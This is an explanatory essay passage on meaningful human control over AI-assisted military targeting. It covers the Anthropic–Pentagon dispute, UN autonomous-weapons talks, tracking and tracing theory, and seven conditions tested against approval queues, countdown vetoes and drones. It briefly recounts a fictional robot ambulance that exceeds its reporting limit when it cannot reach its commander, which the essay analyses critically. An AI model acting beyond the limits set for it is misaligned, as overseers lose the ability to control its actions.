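On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their main concern, according to the headline, was speed. The experiments described earlier partly support their warning. Students accepted most wrong cues even though they could have rejected them, but the cadets resisted wrong advice fairly well. A law that required only human approval would treat both groups as equally effective checks.

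Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had argued with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, over how it could use them. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon resisted the extra restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use," as Mako and Al-Thani describe.

Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. A developer may know better than its customer how its model fails, and a contract can preserve a limit that the Pentagon might later remove from its own policy. The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military fights, because the law and the military's own rules already set the limits. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can replace the government but not a company's management. The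 military also can't base its plans on software that a company might withdraw during a war.

The Pentagon then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing Pentagon policy requirements for human control instead of adding a new restriction. This protection may be weak because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

The disputed clause would have had little effect on an approval queue, because a weapon isn't fully autonomous if a language model summarizes reports on a truck and an officer then orders the strike. Even if Anthropic had won the whole argument, it could still have supplied software that helps staff prepare targets faster than they can check them.

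### What the UN experts agreed

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of September 4–5. The report describes the human role as "control and human judgment." Earlier drafts had used "context-appropriate human judgment and control," and the new order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control." Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to apply "human" to both terms. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because, its delegate said in remarks recorded in a United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

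The new order was probably a concession to the United States. Mako and Al-Thani report that the American delegation had refused the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgment in distinguishing targets, assessing proportionality and taking precautions. In its view, a fixed standard of control would be new law and could hamper its forces against enemies who don't follow it.

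An older question is whether decisions made before launch count as human control. In 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, listed it among the questions for delegations. If such decisions count, an officer who sets a confidence threshold in the morning could be exercising control over an attack that afternoon.

The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the expert group, called for measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." The wording would not set a limit on workload or an acceptable error rate, and it was unclear whether states would be legally required to take these measures. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, asked the group in *Box IV* (2026) to delete an introductory phrase that described the measures in that part of the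 draft as additional to states' legal obligations.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among those the group removed from the final text. The list does not include automation bias. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a later meeting that the final version still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons.

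That requirement is useful but harder to test than the requirements it partly replaced. Engineers can measure how often a detector confuses trucks with launchers, and investigators can check whether a log shows which model marked a target. Centcom had no such log for the al-Qaim strike.

Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, qualified the group's consensus. It stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. It also objected to using the group's work as a step toward a binding treaty.

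### Two more years of talks

The Convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ended early on November 21, 2026. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate." The conference president told reporters that they settled on "develop," according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

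NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven treaty supporters, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed to go further and negotiate binding rules. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disagreements.

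By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were voting parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128 members, but the Convention's decisions require consensus. Russia's delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He accepted that human control helps forces comply with the law but wanted each state to decide how to exercise that control. He also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent.

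Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, says that Russia led the opposition. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said that the American delegates had looked for a compromise. But Washington was unwilling to commit to a binding treaty. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, lists both countries as opponents of such a treaty. The accounts differ on how hard the Americans resisted, but either country could have blocked a negotiating mandate.

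A News reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. It would also limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature," such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A civilian truck becomes a military objective if an army uses it to carry ammunition, but a camera may be unable to detect the cargo. The proposal would therefore stop autonomous weapons from attacking many of the targets that vision models are least able to judge. It would still be difficult to confirm that a tank isn't a decoy, isn't already disabled and doesn't have a surrendering crew.

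UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open." States could also negotiate outside the Convention, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. In a UN General Assembly committee, where a few opponents can't block a resolution, 163 states backed a call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument. A treaty made outside the Convention wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.

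## What meaningful human control over target selection requires

Diplomats have argued about human control for more than a decade without agreeing on what a person must know or be able to do for an attack to count as that person's decision. Campaigners and philosophers have been more specific, and their work supports a list of conditions that an inspector could check in a targeting cell.

### Where the phrase came from

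The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The group's 2013 report called for three things, which the legal scholar Lena Trabucco summarizes in the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*. First, operators and planners need information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason the system suggested a particular object. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

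A vision model cannot easily meet the demand for a reason. An officer who sees a box labeled "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.9 learns that the pixels closely matched that class, but not which features matched. Requiring a positive action would rule out selection by veto.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, set out a fuller framework for delegates to the UN talks. They started from the premises that people broadly reject machines applying force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, doesn't supply that control. They then listed what gives people control over any technology: predictable, reliable and transparent equipment,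 accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

Roff and Moyes's most demanding claim is that a person must judge each attack separately, at the tactical level. A general's order for the whole campaign isn't enough, and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. But the law doesn't fix how large one attack can be. If a day of hunting trucks across a province counts as a single attack, one decision covers every truck. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to keep attacks from being defined this broadly, because commanders are less able to predict what a weapon will do over a wider area, for a longer time or in more complex surroundings.

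The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it was vague. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) credits its "constructive ambiguity," which helped governments with different positions discuss it. Governments could also put off the dispute over how to define an autonomous weapon by asking how much control people should have over weapons in general. Britain's definition was so strict that no existing weapon met it, while the American one arguably covers landmines.

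### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based a philosophical theory of meaningful human control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a severe phobia may fail this test, because they would do the same thing even with strong reasons against it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, the software and the weapon together as one way of deciding, and apply both parts of the test to it.

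The first part of meaningful human control is called tracking. A system tracks human reasons if its behavior would change when the relevant reasons or facts change. Suppose a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers but won't attack one with children beside it. If children are near the launcher, the sensors, software and staff must together detect them and hold the strike. If there are no children, they must not report any. A single correct strike proves little, because there may have been no children nearby, and the system might have attacked even if there had been.

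Tracking can fail because the staff's beliefs don't match the facts on the road, or because the weapon's behavior doesn't respond to the staff's reasons. If the commander learns about the children and decides to wait, but the order can't reach the drone, the attack still goes ahead even though the commander's beliefs are correct.

A system can also get the right answers by relying on the wrong features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. A launcher detector could similarly learn to look for the cleared ground around launchers in its training images. It would score well on a test set of similar images and then mark a farm truck parked on the same kind of ground.

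The strike on the school at Minab appears to have been a tracking failure that didn't depend on a vision model. The wall and the playground changed the reasons for attacking the building, but the target record stayed the same.

The second part of the test is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do, what its use may cause, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The choice that makes someone responsible can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving.

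Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose engineers know that their detector performs badly in green terrain but assume that officers will decide when to use it. The officers know that they will answer for the strikes, but they overestimate the detector because nobody has told them about this weakness. Tracing then fails because no one both understands the detector and is responsible for the strikes. Better training might fix this, but another signature on the approval form wouldn't.

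The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that someone must decide shortly before each attack, while Roorda thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control an attack from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that commanders can currently assess everything they would need to know in advance, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could shut the weapon down.

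Passing both parts of the test doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage controls it, and is guilty for that reason. The theory also doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them, so two people could fully accept it and still disagree about whether a particular approval queue passes.

### Seven conditions for selecting a target

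Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that later definitions of human control share four elements: trained and informed operators, a way to intervene in time, thorough testing, and accountability over the system's whole life. For target selection, these elements and the theory above translate into seven conditions.

The operator has to know what the detector can and can't recognize in order to tell which candidates need a closer look. An operator who knows that the detector was never trained on cranes should be suspicious when it flags a tall shape on a truck bed. An inspector could test this knowledge by asking the operator how often detections scored 0.9 are right in this area, then comparing the answer with the log.

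The operator also needs information beyond the marked image, since they can't tell from the image who owns a truck or what its crew is doing. The software can record which other sources the operator opened before approving the target. An inspector would then have to check that those sources didn't just repeat the detection.

Operators need enough time to use the information they are given. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) warns that an operator without enough time or awareness of the situation becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design. But no fixed number of seconds suits every case. A Just Security article on defining meaningful human control describes a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy fighter beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors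 but, by the article's account, still has meaningful control. The time an operator needs depends on how much is left to decide. A force could measure it by planting known false alarms in the queue, running the queue at different speeds, and finding the pace at which operators start to miss them.

Operators need real authority to refuse a target, because without it they aren't making a decision. An inspector could check how often operators refuse, whether refusing takes more paperwork than approving, and whether a refused target reappears in another officer's queue. A refusal rate near zero could mean that operators are under pressure to approve or that the detector is very accurate. The planted false alarms would help distinguish the two.

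Meaningful control also requires a working way to stop the attack, because the facts can change after approval. Roff and Moyes allow a person, a process or another system to intervene, and say that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A force could test this in exercises by ordering aborts at random moments, some of them under jamming, and recording how late in the attack an abort still worked.

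Limits on place, duration and target type make the other conditions easier to meet, because they reduce what an operator has to foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to road design, where a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. If a weapon wrongly marked 1% of the harmless objects it passed over, it would mark at least one fishing boat on a little under one flight in five over a stretch of sea with 20 of them, and about 100 objects on a flight over a town with 9,950 harmless objects. An inspector could compare the limits in the order with the flight log and with a count of what was in the area.

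Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result, partly to give them a reason to prevent mistakes. The force should be able to name that person before the strike, and the person should be able to explain what the system can't do. Afterward, an inspector could check whether anyone investigated and whether the investigation could include the people who chose the software and set the pace, as well as the operator.

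### Approving a target every 45 seconds

An officer who signs off on 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each. Whether that is enough depends mainly on what other people have already done. If an analyst has spent twenty minutes comparing sources and a lawyer has reviewed the result, the officer is checking a finished case and may have time to notice an old image or a missing document. If the officer is the first person to look carefully, 45 seconds is hardly enough to open a second source and think about it, so the queue fails the conditions on both time and information.

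The queue gives the officer more power over an attack than understanding of it. An attack doesn't proceed without approval, and the officer can refuse. Each approval covers one object, which already limits the location and type of target. The force still needs to set an expiry time for each card in the queue.

The record will also show who approved each target, but that alone doesn't ensure strong accountability. At 45 seconds per target, an officer would approve 640 targets in an eight-hour shift. If 2% were wrong, the officer would answer for about 13 mistaken approvals, many of which they may have had no realistic chance to catch. Whoever decided that 45 seconds was enough should also be accountable for those mistakes.

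Whether an officer has meaningful control can depend on the setting. If the possible targets are warships in open water, their shape, size and radar signals may give strong evidence of what they are, and few civilians are likely to be nearby. A trained officer might meet every condition for meaningful control in 45 seconds. For a pickup truck in a village, the important facts are who is inside and who is close by. The officer can't establish those in 45 seconds unless someone was already watching the truck.

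### A veto with a countdown

Trabucco imagines a future strike in which software on a Reaper drone detects a vehicle carrying enemy forces in a remote area. The software predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and sends the operators a request to authorize a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

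The operator's screen showed this as a request for approval, but in practice it was a veto, because the attack would go ahead if the operator did not respond. The operator had about 14 seconds to understand the situation and object, and may not have known that doing nothing would have the same effect as approving. That was too little time for meaningful control, and the operator probably had too little information as well. The operator could stop the attack only while still working out whether to do so. If three such requests had arrived together, the operator would have had about five seconds for each.

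Accountability is also unclear. Trabucco points to the campaign planner who authorized the drone to strike in remote areas. The planner may have assumed an operator would decide, while the operator may have assumed the drone would wait. The person who programmed the drone to fire when the time ran out made the most important choice, perhaps years earlier and without any particular vehicle in mind.

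A countdown is easier to defend on a ship under missile attack. The crew may have only seconds, but the weapon protects one place for a short period and fires only at fast objects coming toward it, so people can make most of the decision beforehand by setting those limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that no government has challenged Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, in international forums. They are more worried about the Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours while civilians come and go.

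Civilians can be at risk even at sea, where the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. A system that attacks anything flying toward the ship therefore needs much more human checking than one that attacks only objects with the speed and path of a missile.

Designers can also choose whether the system fires or waits when the countdown ends. A ship's crew may die if its defenses do not fire. When a drone does not fire on a truck, the force usually loses one target, which it may find again, so the drone should wait by default.

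### A drone that finishes the attack alone

When a drone pilot marks a truck and the radio link then fails, nobody can intervene, but a person has still chosen the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three naval weapons that give people different degrees of control over that choice. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they fired it. A mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship leaves more to the machine. A crewless boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat may leave still more.

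While a drone follows a truck that the pilot marked, it is tracking a target that a person chose. If it loses the truck and its software looks for a similar vehicle nearby, the software is selecting the new target. The pilot therefore needs to know when the tracking software can switch objects, as well as what the detector can recognize.

The pilot can meet most of the conditions for meaningful human control before marking the truck. They see live video, can wait if they are unsure, and know they are responsible for the attack. They may lack other information, such as a report about who owns the truck. Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer stop the attack, so the remaining question is how much can change before impact.

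In the earlier example, the drone flies on its own for 25 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 35 meters in that time, and a car at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 350 meters. In a village, the pilot would have to know that nobody within those distances was likely to approach the truck, which is rarely possible. Few other vessels are near a warship in open water, and one several kilometers away can't reach it in 25 seconds. At sea, the same drone could therefore adequately meet the condition on stopping, because little is likely to happen that would require anyone to stop it.

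The table applies the seven conditions to a vehicle in a village, which is the harder setting.

| Condition | Approval every 45 seconds | Veto with a countdown | Drone after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the detector's limits | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training, including on the tracker |
| Information beyond the image | Fails unless others gathered it | Usually fails | Partly met by live video |
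| Enough time | Fails unless others checked first | Fails | Usually met before marking |
| Authority to refuse | Met if refusals have no penalty | Met only if the operator acts in time | Met before marking |
| Means to stop | Met until the weapon is beyond recall | Met only during the countdown | Fails once the link fails |
| Limits on place, duration and type | Met if the approval expires | Depends on the planner's order | Met if the drone stays with the truck |
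| Someone answers for the result | Met on paper, but the officer may be a scapegoat | Unclear | Usually met by the pilot |

None of the three meets every condition in the village. The hurried queue may involve less human understanding than the drone. The queue's advantage is that it stops when people do nothing, which matters most when the operator is overloaded.

### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

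Merel Ekelhof, who has studied targeting through interviews and military exercises, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that nobody knows what meaningful human control "actually means in practice." Trabucco adds that some of what Article 36 asked for isn't new, because the laws of war already require commanders to gather information about a target. She also notes that an operator might respond differently to "95 percent likely to be an enemy" than to "5 percent likely not to be," although the two mean the same thing. If the wording can change the decision, it is hard to say how much control the operator had.

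Years before these criticisms, Article 36 (2016) explained that it had always presented the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to structure debate. Roff and Moyes similarly say that governments still have to work out what "meaningful" requires. This is a fair defense of the phrase as a starting point, but it implies that a treaty containing only those words would settle very little. The laws of war already use open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive," which courts and manuals have partly defined through particular cases. A rule on human control would need the same kind of detail, such as a maximum number of targets per officer or a test of the abort system.

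Amoroso and Tamburrini propose one way to make the standard firmer. People would keep three roles: catching the weapon's failures, bearing legal responsibility, and making the moral decision. Strict human control would be the default, and states could allow less only by agreeing on exceptions for specific weapons and uses. Missile defense would be an obvious candidate for an exception.

This puts the burden on whoever wants less control, and it allows for the different rules that a ship and a village need. Its weakness is political, because states that have spent years failing to agree on a general rule might also fail to agree on exceptions, and a military that wanted an exception could stay out of the treaty.

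### Does control belong to the last operator?

Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives her own views, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy rain and cloud. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a choice of weapon. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the target area, a computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot typically does not see the target, gather intelligence about it or do any legal analysis.

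If this routine attack is under human control, the control can't come mainly from the person who pressed the switch. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the people who set the objectives, approve the target, estimate the harm and choose the weapon. Trabucco also includes the engineers who set the system's limits. Under a standard that covers only the last operator, a careful attack could fail because the pilot saw nothing, and a careless one could pass because an officer clicked "accept."

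In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff argues that she and Moyes never required physical control of the weapon. Their framework covered design and training before a war, decisions during attacks, and accountability afterward. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. The remaining dispute is over their insistence that someone must also judge each attack, however good the earlier work was.

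Ekelhof is right about how air forces work, but the compound in her example didn't move, and several people had examined it before takeoff. In a fast queue, an officer reviewing a truck that a model detected four minutes ago may have no earlier reviewers to rely on. People in a long chain can also each assume that someone else has checked, as they did before the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An organization could fairly claim distributed control if, for each condition, it could name the person who met it for a given target.

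*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses the problem that some machines act too fast for people to follow and others too slowly for people to stay alert. It proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" setting out what a weapon may do, modeled on the directives patients write about their treatment in case they later can't decide for themselves. Commanders would first work with the weapon in simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones, until they understood how it behaves.

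Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. They argue that direct control cancels the speed that makes autonomy useful and breaks down when the enemy jams the link. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the overall aim is to save the soldier, and the commander later approves the decision.

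It makes sense to let an ambulance exceed its limits when it can't contact anyone, because waiting could kill the patient. A weapon with the same freedom could strike a truck that the commander would have spared, and the commander couldn't undo the strike. A directive for an attack should therefore require the weapon to stop if it reaches a limit and can't contact anyone.

Human subordinates can also understand an order's purpose and answer for how they carried it out. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander and a machine can't trust each other the way two soldiers can, and rely instead on training, testing and confidence in the machine's performance. They also say a chain of human responsibility always exists, but a chain in which each person made some decision can still fail the tracing test if none of them understood both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

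Command is still a useful idea for the decisions about an attack that people can make in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that earlier decisions allow more time to think, while later ones can use more information about the situation. They recommend making as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for adjustments. For example, a commander can sign a directive prohibiting attacks near a hospital, but the directive can't account for a family that arrives elsewhere ten minutes later.

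### What if the machine is more accurate?

A human check can make results worse. Suppose a detector sends an officer 100 candidates, of which 98 are real launchers. The officer catches one of the two false alarms but wrongly rejects about ten of the launchers, which raises the number of errors from 2 to about 11.

The officer's check prevented one wrongful strike and let ten launchers escape. By this count, it helps only if a wrongful strike does more than about ten times as much harm as a missed launcher. If each escaped launcher kills as many people as the wrongful strike would have, the check leads to many more deaths than it prevents. If most of the launchers are broken or far from any target, it probably saves lives.

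Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, troubled by how often soldiers break the laws of war, suggested early in the debate that machines might do better. He reasoned that machines feel no fear or anger and that engineers could program them to hold their fire more readily. But he also described "daunting problems," including the need for software that distinguishes targets better than people do, and didn't assume that anyone would solve them.

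The software's advantage in the example also applies only to recognizing launchers. It doesn't establish that the software is better at judging whether a crew is surrendering or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A detector that is right 98% of the time in one province may do much worse in the next, so someone has to notice the change, preferably without waiting for casualty reports.

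Some critics, including the Holy See, hold that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong in principle, even if the machine were more accurate than people at everything. Evidence of accuracy can't refute this view, but anyone who holds it has to accept some additional deaths if human decisions turn out to be worse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, argue that people can delegate a decision and remain responsible for it, provided that the system meets both of their conditions.

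The case for removing the human check is strongest in missile defense, where people are slow to react and the targets are objects. In a village, a force could get much of the benefit of automation by letting software stop attacks but not start them. If the software detected someone near a targeted truck, it would block the strike even if an officer had approved it. If it detected nobody, the officer would still have to look, because a detector that misses one person in ten can't establish that the street is empty.
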